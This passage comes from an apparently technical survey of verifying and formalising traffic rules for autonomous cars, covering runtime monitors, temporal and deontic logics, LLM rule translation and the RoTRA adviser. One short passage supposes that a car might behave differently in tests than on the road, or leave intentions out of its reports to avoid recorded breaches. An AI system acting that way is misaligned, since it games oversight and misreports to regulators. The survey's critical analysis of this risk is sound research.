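A prohibition removes actions. If P(s) is the set of prohibited actions, the agent may choose from

N(s) = C(s) \ P(s),

which means everything in C(s) that is not in P(s). This always lies inside C(s), so an engineer can add as many prohibitions as they like without making the model unsafe.

But norms may leave the agent with no permitted action. Suppose a comfort rule prohibits braking harder than 3 m/s². When the gap is unsafe and the car is moving, C(s) contains only braking at 5 to 8 m/s², so N(s) is empty. In the hybrid program, a run that fails every test ends. "No run leads to a collision" is then still true, but only because the model has no run that continues past this point. A real car keeps moving, probably at its last acceleration. The refinement argument therefore needs a second condition, that N(s) is never empty.

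An obligation may instead force the agent to act outside C(s). Suppose a programmer adds the Highway Code's advice to give room to people stopped at the roadside, but omits the Code's condition that the move must be safe, and writes the rule as "if somebody is stopped on the hard shoulder, change right". If a car is alongside in the middle lane, the agent steers into it. Model checking would catch this mistake, because the agent would change right without believing "safe right".

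Since an obligation to do something is also a prohibition on not doing it, an agent that respects both the norm and the safety constraint again has no action left if the obligatory action lies outside C(s). The program has to specify what happens then. If O(s) is the set of actions that fulfil the agent's obligations, a simple rule is:

- If C(s) and O(s) have actions in common, choose one of those.
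- Otherwise, choose any action in C(s).

This keeps the agent within C(s) and always leaves it at least one allowed action, because the verified controller always allows a moving car to brake and a stopped car to stay where it is. A priority order that ranks safety above every norm has the same effect.

### What to recheck after a change

The separation between the two results saves work when something changes, because most changes affect only one of them.

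| Change | Model checking of the agent | Collision proof | Other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new rule, such as giving room to stopped vehicles | Repeat, with any new percepts | Still valid | Check that the agent always has a permitted action and can still reach its goals |
| A longer distance for starting to overtake | Still valid, since AJPF already tried every combination of percepts | Still valid | Test whether the car still overtakes sensibly |
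| A trailer or a wet road | Still valid | Still valid, since it holds for any constants | Measure the new braking and acceleration, then recalculate "safe" |
| A different model of how cars move or brake | Still valid if the percepts and commands stay the same | Repeat for two cars | Derive a new gap condition |
| Driving on the right | Repeat | Still valid | Check the sensors, maps and lane numbers |

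The fourth row relies on the structure of the proof by Loos and colleagues. The stages that add more cars and lanes don't depend on the details of control or motion, so only the two-car stage needs a new proof.

Some changes are safe only because of the surrounding program. For example, a plan might change lanes without testing "safe right" because the only plan that calls it has just tested it. Prebet and Platzer call this a local refinement. The engineer has to prove that the change is a refinement under a stated condition, and that the condition holds at that point in the program. If a later rule calls the same plan from somewhere else, the engineer has to prove that the condition holds there too.

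A move to France shows what each check can find. Cars there keep right and overtake on the left, so the programmer has to mirror the lane rules. The collision proof makes no distinction between left and right and needs no change. Three mistakes are easy to make:

- The programmer reverses the commands but forgets the guards, so the agent changes left when it believes "safe right". AJPF would report this, because the property for changing left would fail.
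- The new map numbers the lanes from the right. The software below the agent carries out "change right" by adding one to the lane number, so the car would now move left, into a lane that nobody has checked. AJPF would find nothing wrong, because the agent's decision is correct.
- The car reads a speed limit of 130 km/h as 130 mph. It then breaks the law by a wide margin but still keeps a safe distance, since the gap condition depends on the car's actual speed.

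### Monitors derived from the proof

All of this still assumes that the model resembles the real car. A monitor can check that assumption while the car drives. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) describes ModelPlex, a method that derives such a monitor from a verified model.

Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, explain how this works. Let x stand for the last measured state and x⁺ for the new one. The monitor has to answer whether the model could have got from one to the other in a single cycle, which in their logic is roughly

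⟨α⟩(x = x⁺),

where α is one cycle of control and motion. Evaluating this directly would mean searching through possible runs while the car is driving. ModelPlex does the work in advance, by using a proof to simplify the question to one about arithmetic. The monitor then only has to put in the measurements. Because the simplification is itself a proof, the monitor's formula comes with a guarantee that it preserves safety.

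For the two-car controller, one can work out the check on the agent's commands by hand. If a⁺ is the acceleration that the agent asks for, the command passes if

(−B ≤ a⁺ ≤ −b) ∨ (safe ∧ −B ≤ a⁺ ≤ A) ∨ (v_f = 0 ∧ a⁺ = 0).

This is the condition that a⁺ belongs to C(s), applied to each command as it arrives. If a command fails this condition, a simple fallback can replace it, here braking at b or harder. The agent then does not need to be verified and can have any norms.

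Such a monitor handles several of the failures described above. If an agent waits too long, its last acceleration stays in effect until the gap becomes unsafe and the monitor rejects it. The monitor also receives the combined output of two programs, so it can catch an unsafe combination, provided it checks the gap in both lanes during a lane change. It can't ensure that the car reaches its destination, and it may make the journey less comfortable, because it can only brake.

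It also can't detect a faulty radar if it uses the same radar. Mitsch and Platzer extend the method to systems with uncertain sensors, but the engineer still has to supply limits on the sensor error.

A monitor that also checks motion can detect wrong constants in the model. Suppose the car brakes for half a second at a nominal 5 m/s², which should slow it from 30 m/s to 27.5 m/s, but its measured speed is 28.5 m/s. No run of the model produces that speed, so the monitor raises an alarm. By then, the car may already be too close to stop in time with its real brakes. The alarm is more useful if light braking early in a journey triggers it than if emergency braking does.

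### The Autoware study

Ishii built a monitor of this type by hand for the Autoware controller that follows a planned path. The controller receives a series of waypoints, each with a position and a speed, and calculates how to steer and accelerate towards them.

Ishii first described the controller as a hybrid program close to the real software. Its trigonometry made proofs difficult, so Ishii proved the results for a looser model with two conditions on the commands. Roughly, the waypoint must lie close to the arc the car is steering along, and the car must have enough distance left to reach the right speed.

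Ishii then proved that every run of the detailed program is also a run of the looser model if a starting condition holds and no command breaks either of these two conditions. This is the refinement argument again, except that the monitor checks the condition for each drive instead of someone proving it in advance for all drives.

To test this, Ishii gave the software 163 driving tasks on a map of Shinjuku in Tokyo, using a simple built-in simulator and a more realistic one called AWSIM. A script divided the recordings into about 2,000 to 2,800 overlapping stretches per simulator, each ending when the car reached the waypoint it was aiming for when the stretch began. The table shows the results when reaching a waypoint means coming within 0.2 metres of its position and 0.8 m/s of its speed.

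| Result | Simple simulator | AWSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Starting condition not met | 9.4% | 11.2% |
| All conditions met, waypoint reached | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| All conditions met, waypoint missed | 0% | 0% |
| A condition broken, waypoint reached | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| A condition broken, waypoint missed | 5.7% | 10.3% |

The third row, the most important, shows that the car never missed the waypoint when it met all the conditions, in either simulator or at any tolerance Ishii tried. The proof alone doesn't guarantee this, because its liveness theorem establishes only that *some* sequence of commands reaches the waypoint. The absence of misses is evidence about how Autoware's controller chooses its commands. It doesn't cover the 7 tasks in the simple simulator and 19 in AWSIM that produced no recordings because planning or control failed, or stretches with incomplete recordings.

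The proof covers only the drives that meet the conditions, and the tolerance strongly affects how many do. With a tolerance of 0.05 metres instead of 0.2, the share of stretches that met every condition and reached the waypoint fell to 63.9% in the simple simulator and 43.7% in AWSIM.

The recordings also show that the software departs from its own settings. The controller is supposed to limit acceleration to 1 m/s² in either direction, but Ishii found values of up to 2.5 m/s². Ishii set the model's limit at 1.5 m/s² to include most of these, and the monitor counted the rest as violations. The model also assumes that a control step lasts at most 0.03 seconds, the longest that Ishii observed, but the software allows steps of up to 0.06 seconds. On a busier computer, steps could therefore run longer than the model assumes and still be within the software's limits.

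Ishii's monitor analysed recordings after each drive, so it could not have replaced a bad command. Ishii thinks the monitor is fast enough to run during a drive, but has not yet built a version that intervenes.

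## Logical languages for traffic rules

The motorway agent has no single statement of its lane rule, because its goals, contexts and guards each contain part of it. To check whether any program keeps left, an engineer has to write the rule down separately, in a language that a computer can evaluate. For "keep left unless overtaking", the language has to express four things:

- Time: the driver goes back after overtaking, once it is safe.
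- Space: there is room in the lane to the left.
- Duty: the driver ought to go back, but may fail to.
- Exceptions: the rule gives way to overtaking, a closed lane or people stopped at the roadside.

Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues, in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, formalise each rule in two steps. Codification puts the structure of the rule into logic and leaves terms such as "overtaking" undefined. Concretisation then defines those terms using positions, speeds and distances. They consider the second step harder, and much of the evidence below supports them.

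### Linear temporal logic

The operators □, ◇ and U from the earlier sections belong to linear temporal logic (LTL). Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, use it for German dual carriageways and write every rule as □(premise → conclusion). They list the exceptions to a rule and add the negation of each to the premise. In that form, the British lane rule is roughly

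□((¬overtaking ∧ ¬left lane closed ∧ ¬people stopped at roadside) → in left lane).

This version is too strict about time, because it requires the car to be in the left lane at the instant it finishes overtaking. Replacing "in left lane" with "◇ in left lane" is too lenient, because the car can then put off its return forever.

The German rule, to keep as far to the right as possible, has different exceptions from the British one. On roads outside towns with three or more lanes, a driver may stay in the middle lane where there is a vehicle in the right-hand lane "even if only now and then". This may be legal in Germany but contrary to the Highway Code in Britain, so swapping left and right in the British formula would not give the German rule. An engineer would also have to decide how often "now and then" is. Esterle and colleagues analysed the German rule but left formalizing it to future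 work.

The definition of "overtaking" is more problematic. Rizaldi and colleagues define it by four moments: the car touches the lane divider, is fully in the next lane, touches the divider again on its way back, and is fully back in its original lane. If their program finds the first two moments but not the last two, it discards them, so a car that pulls out and never returns doesn't count as overtaking. One of their formulas requires a safe distance to the car behind whenever an overtaking manoeuvre begins. It wouldn't apply to that car, even if the car pulled out dangerously.

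Under this definition, whether a car is overtaking also depends on whether it later moves back. A program that analyses a recording can check this, but an agent still in the middle lane can't. Esterle and colleagues avoid the problem by following a 1968 German court ruling that passing a vehicle is enough to count as overtaking.

German law also tells drivers to return to the right as soon as possible after overtaking, which legal commentary treats as a special case of keeping right. Rizaldi and colleagues write this as

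□(merging ↔ safe to return).

The two-way arrow requires the car to start returning exactly when the gap is large enough, even if another lorry is just ahead in the right-hand lane. Because the rule has exceptions, Esterle and colleagues relax it to require only that the car not return before it is safe. But a car that never returns satisfies the relaxed rule, so the rule would not catch the mistake that leaves the motorway agent in the middle lane.

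The work in the theorem prover Isabelle is strongest on concretisation, which means defining the terms in traffic rules precisely. Rizaldi and colleagues model each lane as the area between two chains of line segments and prove that their test for whether a point is in a lane is correct. Isabelle then generates the monitoring code from the definitions used in the proof, which avoids errors from translating them into code by hand.

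### Deadlines and thresholds

Metric temporal logic (MTL) adds time limits to the operators. With ten seconds as the limit, the lane rule might be

□(□[0,10](¬overtaking ∧ safe left ∧ clear left) → ◇[0,10] in left lane).

If, for ten seconds, the car isn't overtaking and the left lane is safe and clear, the car must be in that lane at some point during that time. This rule is much closer to what the Highway Code means, although the ten-second period isn't in the Code. It has a loophole in busy traffic, because the car never has to return to the left lane if that lane is briefly unsafe every nine seconds.

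Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, present nine MTL rules for German motorways. Their rule on following distance shows what the time limits are for. In shortened form, it is

□((same lane ∧ other car ahead ∧ ¬O[0,3] cut-in) → safe distance),

where O[0,3] means "at some time in the last three seconds" and "cut-in" marks the start of the manoeuvre. If another car cuts in, the driver has three seconds to restore the gap. The collision proof for the motorway agent requires a car to brake as soon as the gap is unsafe, so a car could obey this traffic rule while violating its safety constraint.

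None of the nine is a general rule to keep right. The nearest forbids driving faster than traffic in a lane to the left, with exceptions for congestion and similar conditions. To apply it, Maierhofer and colleagues had to put numbers on several vague phrases:

| Phrase | Definition |
|---|---|
| Congestion | At least three vehicles ahead in the lane at 10 km/h or less |
| Slow-moving traffic | The same, at 30 km/h or less |
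| Queue of vehicles | The same, at 60 km/h or less |
| Only slightly faster | Less than 20 km/h faster |

The choice of numbers can greatly change what a rule requires, even when its formula looks the same. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking of 10 m/s² for the car behind and 10.5 m/s² for the car in front, two cars at 30 m/s need a gap of only about 11 metres. The gap was 55 metres in the earlier example and is 60 metres under the Highway Code's two-second rule.

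Maierhofer and colleagues tested eight of the rules on several-second recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles. About 63% of the vehicles kept a safe distance throughout, 78% kept to the speed limits and 37% obeyed all eight rules.

They left out the ninth rule because the recordings had no slip roads. It forbids moving into the right-hand lane when a vehicle ahead is about to join from a slip road. Its formula tests whether that vehicle *eventually* joins, so this is another rule that a monitor can apply to a recording but a driving agent can apply only by predicting what the other vehicle will do. *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, by Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, extends the approach to junctions with traffic lights, with signs and with neither.

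### Degrees of compliance

LTL and MTL formulas are either true or false, so a gap one metre too short counts the same as a gap fifty metres too short. Signal temporal logic (STL) can instead give a number for how well a car complies. In *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025) consider this useful for rules about a "sufficient" distance.

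In the usual scoring method, the score for "the gap is at least 55 metres" is the gap minus 55. "And" takes the lower of two scores, and "or" takes the higher. "Always" takes the lowest score over the whole period, and "eventually" takes the highest. If the gap shrinks from 80 to 50 metres and then grows again, the score for "always at least 55 metres" is −5.

The "always" operator keeps only the lowest score, which suits rules about gaps better than rules about lanes. If the score for "in left lane" is the distance by which the car is inside the lane, or minus the distance by which it is outside, a car in the middle lane might score −3.5 metres whether it stays there for ten seconds or an hour. An engineer could instead score how many seconds the car is overdue in the left lane, but would then need to decide how many seconds in the wrong lane are as bad as a gap that is one metre too short.

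### Spatial logic

In all the formulas so far, "safe left" and "in left lane" are single terms whose geometry is defined elsewhere. Schwammberger and Alves (2021), in *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules*, put the geometry into the formula itself. Their logic, USL-TR (Urban Spatial Logic for Traffic Rules), describes what occupies each stretch of road. For example, a car A that has a safe gap at the junction ahead satisfies

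(re(A) ∧ ¬cs) ⌢ (free ∧ ¬cs) ⌢ (sg(A) ∧ cs).

Here re(A) is the space reserved for the car, cs means "on the junction", and ⌢ joins one stretch of road to the next. The formula describes, in order along the road, the car, free space before the junction, and a safe gap sg(A) on the junction.

Logics of this family can also place one formula above another to describe neighbouring lanes. A car E might be breaking the lane rule if this holds while it is not overtaking:

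```
free ∧ ℓ ≥ size_E      (lane to the left)
re(E)                  (the car's own lane)
```

The top line means there is a free stretch at least as long as the car needs. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (Alves and Schwammberger, 2022) leaves that length undefined because it depends on the road surface, the weather and the car's brakes. The formula also describes a single moment, while overtaking is a sequence of events.

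To add the sequence, they first draw each rule as a behaviour diagram, a kind of flowchart. They then turn the diagram into a timed automaton, much like the UPPAAL model of the junction rules but with USL-TR formulas as conditions on its steps.

Alves and Schwammberger want to build a "Digital Highway Code" this way and derive BDI agents from the automata. The one plan they sketch is triggered when there is no potential collision, its guard requires that no pedestrian is ahead, and its action is to check for a gap. The sketch would need more work because a trigger in such an agent is an event, such as a potential collision ending. That event never happens at an empty junction, so the agent might never start to check for a gap.

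They also list problems that no choice of logic solves. Some rules make no sense for a machine, such as the ban on using a phone while driving. Others depend on equipment that can fail, so the car needs another rule when a traffic light is broken or graffiti covers a sign.

### Duties and exceptions

Temporal formulas describe what happens, so reading □ as the "ought" of a traffic rule causes problems, as *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2020) shows. In temporal logic, □p implies p, so every duty would automatically be fulfilled. If a car broke a rule anyway, p would be false, and any conclusion would follow from the contradiction. The logic therefore can't be used to work out what the car should do next.

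Most of the work above avoids this problem by leaving duties out of the formula. The formula describes lawful driving, and a monitor reports a violation when the formula is false. This is enough to assess a recording. But an agent that has stayed too long in the middle lane also needs a rule for what to do next, and the engineer has to write that rule separately.

Deontic logic represents duties directly, and its defeasible versions also represent exceptions. Governatori, Bhuiyan and colleagues have used defeasible deontic logic for traffic rules. In this style, with O for "obligatory" and P for "permitted", the lane rule could be:

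```
r1:  on motorway                              ⇒  O(left lane)
r2:  overtaking                               ⇒  P(not left lane)
r3:  people stopped at roadside, safe right   ⇒  O(not left lane)
     r2 > r1,   r3 > r1
```

The arrow ⇒ means the conclusion holds unless a stronger rule defeats it, and the last line shows which rules are stronger. Each rule corresponds to a sentence in the Highway Code. When the government added the advice about people on the hard shoulder in 2021, an engineer would have needed to add only r3 and its priority over r1. In the LTL version, the same change requires rewriting the existing formula's premise. Some defeasible logics can also express a fallback duty, such as moving left at the next safe gap, that applies once the car has broken the original duty.

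These four lines don't specify how soon the car must return or how much room it needs, so they need a temporal or spatial logic alongside them. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) describes LegalRuleML, a standard file format for rules of this kind. It marks each rule as an obligation, permission or prohibition and can be converted into defeasible deontic logic.

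### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety in Horty's logic

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas use a deontic logic by the philosopher John Horty, in which duties follow from preferences. The logic represents the future as a tree of possible histories, each with a numerical value. An action rules out some histories and leaves others open. An agent "sees to it that A" if A is true in every history that its action leaves open. An action is optimal if no other action is better whatever the other agents do. The agent ought to see to it that A if every optimal action guarantees A.

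One of their examples is a car behind a slower one on a road with oncoming traffic. Staying behind has a higher value than risking a head-on collision, so the car ought not to pull out. If it pulls out anyway, it ought to return to its lane quickly, because the best remaining histories are those in which it does. This second duty follows from the same values and doesn't need a separate rule.

In this logic, "keep left unless overtaking" is a conditional duty to see to it that the car is in the left lane, given that it is not overtaking. The designer has to choose values that produce this duty, but those values may also produce others. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas point out that anything the optimal actions guarantee becomes a duty. If every optimal action happens to keep the motor's energy use low, then low energy use becomes a duty, although no traffic law requires it.

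They applied the logic to Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), the rules from Mobileye whose gap formula matches the one for the motorway agent. Several of the rules turned out to need careful wording:

- "Do not hit someone from behind" is impossible to obey once a collision is unavoidable. They changed it to a duty not to cause such a collision when the car could avoid it.
- "Right-of-way is given, not taken" has a stranger result in its simplest form. If a car skids into a junction and cannot stop, its duty becomes to make everybody else give way.
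- A car that wants to change lane should not wait forever for a perfect gap. As they read it, this rule requires a car to force its way in sometimes, whereas rule 133 of the Highway Code advises drivers not to make others change course or speed.

The most serious result is that RSS, as Shea-Blymyer and Abbas interpret it, allows a car to facilitate an accident between other cars. RSS makes a car responsible only for potential accidents that involve the car itself. Yet a car that keeps braking for no reason can lead the driver behind it to brake, and a third car may then hit the second. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas interpret RSS as allowing the first car not to refrain from facilitating such an accident. This amounts to allowing the car to facilitate it, because refraining from refraining is equivalent to doing in Horty's logic.

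The derivation is valid, but it depends on the translation. In the logic, a car "sees to" an accident only if the accident happens in every history that its action leaves open. Needless braking usually makes an accident more likely without guaranteeing it, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover the ordinary case. It is also debatable whether "not responsible for" means "allowed to". The analysis does show a gap in RSS, which has no rule against indirectly endangering other people.

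Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also give a model-checking algorithm, which finds an agent's optimal actions and tests whether all of them guarantee a given result. A designer can use it to check whether the agent has a duty, such as keeping left, but not whether the agent fulfils that duty.

### Structured English

Few traffic lawyers can read any of these formulas. At the University of Warwick, Irvine, Bruto da Costa and colleagues, in *Structured Natural Language for expressing Rules of the Road*, therefore propose a restricted form of English, which they plan to translate automatically into logic. In their syntax, the lane rule would be something like this:

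```
IF Road type is Motorway you MUST:
- Use left lane
UNLESS performing Overtake
```

A lawyer could check this easily, but the original rule has no MUST. The language has only MUST and MUST NOT, so it expresses the Highway Code's advice as legal requirements. This also happens in the paper's own examples, such as Rule 162, which says drivers "should" make sure the road is sufficiently clear before overtaking. The translation says they MUST.

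The paper rewrites three rules from the Highway Code and one from the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, the treaty behind many national traffic laws. Its translation of rule 236 changes the law in two ways. The original forbids fog lights unless visibility is seriously reduced. The translation forbids them only in fog, so a driver could use them on a clear night. It also requires drivers to turn them on in fog when visibility is seriously reduced, whereas the original only lifts the ban.

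These mistakes are easy to see because the translation is in English, which is a good argument for the method. But a rule can be valid in the language and still be imprecise, as "Keep well back" and "Take extra care" are. Irvine and colleagues accept that a computer can't verify such terms without further data, and they let the rule's writer choose between "sufficient" and "greater than 10m".

### Translation by language models

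Translating a whole traffic code into logic by hand would take a long time, so researchers have tried to automate it. Large language models are now the most common way to translate ordinary language into temporal logic, according to *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026). The review *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025) describes TR2MTL, which uses GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to translate rules from German law and the Vienna Convention into metric temporal logic (MTL).

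Zin and colleagues translate into Prolog, a programming language made up of logical rules. A single prompt takes the model through four stages:

1. It identifies who is acting, the action, the conditions, any exceptions, and whether the rule is an obligation, prohibition or permission. It also lists facts that the rule takes for granted.
2. It describes the driving scene in ordinary language, including details the rule omits, such as which lane carries oncoming traffic.
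3. It turns the scene and the rule into Prolog, using a list of 60 existing terms where they fit.
4. It sets out the original rule, the analysis, the code and a short explanation together, so that a person can check them.

The test set was 20 rules that German courts had derived from one road marking, the solid white line. One rule forbids drivers from using the oncoming lane to overtake on a road with such a line. The model correctly applied the ban only to overtaking that uses the oncoming lane, since a driver may still overtake without crossing the line.

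Human assessors judged 15 of the four-stage method's 20 translations correct. The same model, GPT-4.1, got 12 right when it translated directly from ordinary language with 19 worked examples, and 11 when the input was a simplified version of Logical English, a restricted form of English for legal rules. The four-stage method corrected four of direct translation's errors and introduced one, a difference too small to rule out chance. GPT-4.1 is now an old model, so newer ones may well do better.

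The types of error are more informative than the totals:

- Direct translation confused "and" with "or" in a rule about a lane for traffic going straight ahead or turning left.
- All three methods failed on a rule that forbids a driver to start overtaking if the lane is too narrow to do so without crossing the line. They missed the connection between the width and the ban.
- Rules that unfold over time, such as "Stop until the light turns green", tended to become fixed prohibitions, because Prolog has no built-in temporal operators.
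- The model often left vague terms undefined. It wrote `safe_distance(Vehicle, FrontVehicle)` without specifying a distance.
- It handled many "unless" clauses correctly but did not consistently say which of two conflicting rules takes priority.

A better model could avoid the first two errors, and a different target language would help with the third. The fourth is different because the law doesn't give a distance, so a model that supplied one would be making a legal decision.

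### Who can certify a translation

In *Formalising Traffic Rules for Accountability of Autonomous Vehicles*, Rizaldi and Althoff argue that a vehicle that provably always satisfies the formal rules cannot be held responsible for a collision. The argument works only if the formal rules mean the same as the law. Irvine and colleagues cite earlier work that calls this the congruence problem.

A theorem prover such as Isabelle can show that a program detects overtaking exactly as the engineer defined it, but not that a court would accept the definition. *Semantic Consistency and Correctness Verification of Digital Traffic Rules* criticises several of the formalisations above for lacking evidence that they work for real automated vehicles.

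Esterle and colleagues suggest that if nearly every driver in recorded traffic violates a formula, the formula is probably wrong. However, about a quarter of the lane changes in their recordings failed the test for a safe distance to the car behind. Many drivers may cut in too closely, or the test may be too strict, and the recordings alone don't show which.

Lawyers are better placed to judge whether a formula matches the law, provided they have a version they can read. Maierhofer and colleagues restate each rule in precise ordinary language before writing the formula, so that lawyers can check the restatement. Engineers then have to show that the formula matches it. It would also help to have lawyers judge a set of driving scenes, including borderline ones, and compare their verdicts with the formula's results. This may well reveal errors that lawyers would miss in the formula itself, such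 as a missing bracket that allows fog lights on a clear night.

Even so, lawyers can only predict how a court would rule. Courts sometimes set numerical thresholds, as when German courts held that a lorry must be at least 10 km/h faster than the vehicle it overtakes. Esterle and colleagues use the same figure for cars because they found no other. But courts rule only on the cases brought to them, and a case about whether a car should return to the left lane within ten seconds or twenty is unlikely.

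In Britain, the government is the obvious body to approve such numbers, since the Secretary of State already revises the Highway Code and will decide which vehicles may drive themselves. The government could publish an official formal version of the Code, including the thresholds, and update it whenever the Code changes. But a court could still read the English text differently unless Parliament gave the formal version legal force.

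## Keeping the rules in a separate adviser or supervisor

An engineer can keep traffic rules in a separate component that the agent consults before it acts, instead of writing them into the agent's plans. Some of these components only give advice, while others remove forbidden actions before the agent chooses.

### The Rules of the Road Advisor

Collenette, Dennis and Fisher (2022), in *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road*, describe an adviser called RoTRA (Rules of the Road Advisor). The car sends it three inputs:

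- Its context, either "standard" or "emergency", because most of the Highway Code does not apply in an emergency. (The motorway agent's contexts, "moving left" and "overtaking", are a different idea.)
- Its beliefs, such as that the traffic light is red.
- Its intentions, such as approaching the light.

Each rule is a line of Prolog with a name, a context, a list of beliefs, a list of intentions and a list of actions. This one comes from rule 226, on driving in poor visibility:

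```
rule(r226a, standard, [visibilitySeriouslyReduced], [],
     [must-headlights_on, should-fog_lights_on]).
```

A rule r applies in a situation s if

beliefs(r) ⊆ beliefs(s) ∧ intentions(r) ⊆ intentions(s) ∧ context(r) = context(s).

A rule applies when the contexts match and the car has reported everything on the rule's two lists. RoTRA then returns the actions of every rule that applies, each labelled "must" or "should". For example, if a car leaves its fog lights on after the fog clears, RoTRA returns four "must" actions: turn off the fog lights, drive with care and attention, show consideration for others, and do not drive dangerously. The car can do only the first directly, and an engineer still has to work out what the other three require.

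Collenette and colleagues went through all 307 rules of the Code by hand. They left out rules that make no sense for an automated car, such as the advice against tinted glasses in poor visibility, and split others into several parts. They ended up with 313 Prolog rules, including some duplicates kept so that readers could compare the program with the Code.

The format has no way to require that the car *lacks* a belief. "Keep left unless overtaking" would therefore need "not overtaking" as a belief in its own right:

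```
rule(r264, standard, [onMotorway, notOvertaking], [],
     [should-use_left_lane]).
```

As a result, within one context an extra belief can add advice but never remove any. If the car reports people stopped at the roadside, another rule can add "should move out of the left lane", but RoTRA still returns "should use the left lane". It doesn't check for such conflicts and leaves the car to decide which advice to follow.

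### A car that obeys only the "must" rules

Collenette and colleagues tested RoTRA in a simple grid simulation. One agent followed all the advice. Another, which they call "morally bankrupt", followed only the "must" actions and otherwise tried to finish as fast as possible.

| Scenario | Agent that follows all the advice | Agent that follows only "must" |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic light | Obeys the light | Obeys the light |
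| Slow vehicle ahead | Overtakes safely and returns to the left lane | Overtakes safely and stays in the overtaking lane |
| Right turn across traffic | Waits for oncoming traffic to pass | Turns in front of oncoming traffic |

In the overtaking scenario, the second agent ends up out of the left lane with no plan to return, as the motorway agent does in its printed program. But here the advice to move back is on record, along with what the agent believed at the time, so an investigator could tell whether the agent ignored the rule or misjudged the situation.

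Collenette and colleagues describe this agent's driving as strictly legal, but they would fail it in a driving test. The legality of the right turn is doubtful, because careless driving is an offence and RoTRA labels care and consideration as "must". The agent ignored both, presumably because it had no way to turn them into actions. Collenette and colleagues suggest that following the specific "should" advice can often substitute for these vague duties, and the right turn is a good example.

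### Checking a car without its source code

Manufacturers are often unwilling to publish their code, and a neural network would be hard to inspect anyway. With RoTRA, a regulator could test a car without knowing how it makes decisions, by putting it through a set of scenarios and recording what it reported, what advice it received and what it did.

This works only if the car reports its beliefs and intentions truthfully and behaves the same way in tests as on the road. Collenette and colleagues assume both, but point to the Volkswagen emissions scandal as a case where software behaved differently during testing.

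In a test, the regulator knows the real situation and can compare it with the car's reports. On the road, a car could avoid a recorded breach by leaving something out of its reports. RoTRA advises stopping at a red light only if the car reports an intention to approach one, so a car that omits this intention never receives the advice. A regulator would need independent evidence, such as roadside cameras, to detect the omission.

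### Junction rules in Logical English

Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025), in *Mind the Gaps*, encode the Highway Code's junction rules in Logical English, which a program translates into Prolog. In this notation, the lane rule might be:

```
a vehicle should use the left lane
if the vehicle is on a motorway
and it is not the case that
    the vehicle is overtaking.
```

Unlike RoTRA's format, this one allows "not", so a new belief can withdraw advice. A lawyer can also read it, but mistakes are still possible. For example, in a later version of the system, the rule about giving way to pedestrians applies when a vehicle is at a junction and a pedestrian is crossing, even if they are at different junctions.

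Sartor and colleagues tested the rules in a simulation with three roads and two junctions. Before entering a junction, a vehicle queries the Prolog rules to find out whether it may. Other programs handle violations:

1. A monitor, which plays the part of a traffic camera, watches one stretch of road. If the light is red and a vehicle is not stopped, it records a potential violation.
2. A validator, which plays the part of a police officer or judge, receives this record and further information about the vehicle.
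3. The validator checks whether the rules allowed that vehicle to enter. If they did, the violation is "mitigated". If not, it is "punishable".

An ordinary car that runs a red light therefore commits a punishable violation, while an ambulance commits a mitigated one. The monitor's rule doesn't include the stop line, so a car still braking for the light would also violate it unless the monitor covers only the junction.

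*A Legal Logic Programming Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, the later version by Sartor and Wyner, is for cars in which machine learning proposes an action and the logical rules check it. A car can also pass the validator a "justification" for breaking a rule, such as taking a patient to hospital. As printed, the framework lets any justification create an exception, so being late for a meeting would count as much as a medical emergency. Sartor and Wyner describe this part as work in progress.

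Each car also has a stock of penalty tokens and can break a "must" rule only if it has enough left to cover the penalty. It becomes less likely to break rules as the tokens run out. Suppose a car starts with 12 tokens and a 40% chance of breaking a rule at each opportunity. After a violation that uses 3 tokens, it has 9 tokens and a 30% chance, and after four such violations both are zero. This may be a reasonable model of human drivers with points on their licences, but a car with an allowance for offences would fit badly with the Automated Vehicles Act, which requires an acceptably low risk of committing them.

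Both papers demonstrate a design. Neither measures how often the vehicles comply.

### Agents that can choose to break a norm

Researchers had built agents that reason about norms long before these traffic systems. *NoA* (Kollingbaum and Norman, 2003) presents an agent architecture for carrying out contracts. In it, obligations motivate the agent to act, prohibitions restrict it, and permissions allow it to pursue certain activities.

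*Informed Deliberation during Norm-Governed Practical Reasoning* (Kollingbaum and Norman, 2006) describes an agent that handles conflicts by keeping actions that would break a norm and labelling them with the norms concerned. The agent may still choose such an action. If the left lane were flooded, a car built this way would still have "stay in the middle lane" among its options, marked as a breach of the lane rule.

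Alcaraz notes that NoA has no punishments and that its agents break a norm only when they cannot comply. Alcaraz also describes a later BDI design by Meneguzzi and Luck, which changes the agent's plans while the agent runs. When the agent accepts a new prohibition, it removes the plans that would violate it, and when it accepts an obligation, it generates plans to fulfil it. In a car, this would mean the programmer doesn't have to rewrite the plans by hand, but any model checking of the old plans would no longer apply.

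*Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (Tummala and Inclezan, 2025) gives each violation a penalty so that an agent can compare different ways of breaking the rules. The example is a car in a town with 14 locations, where, for instance, the penalty is 1 to 3 points for speeding and 3 for entering a "Do not enter" road. The planner minimises penalties first and travel time second in normal mode, and reverses that order in emergency mode.

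For one journey, the normal plan took 67 units of time and broke no rules. The emergency plan took 30 units and received 15 penalty points for speeding on all four roads and ignoring a "Do not enter" sign. Even in an emergency, however, the planner rejects any plan that breaks a rule protecting pedestrians or children near school buses.

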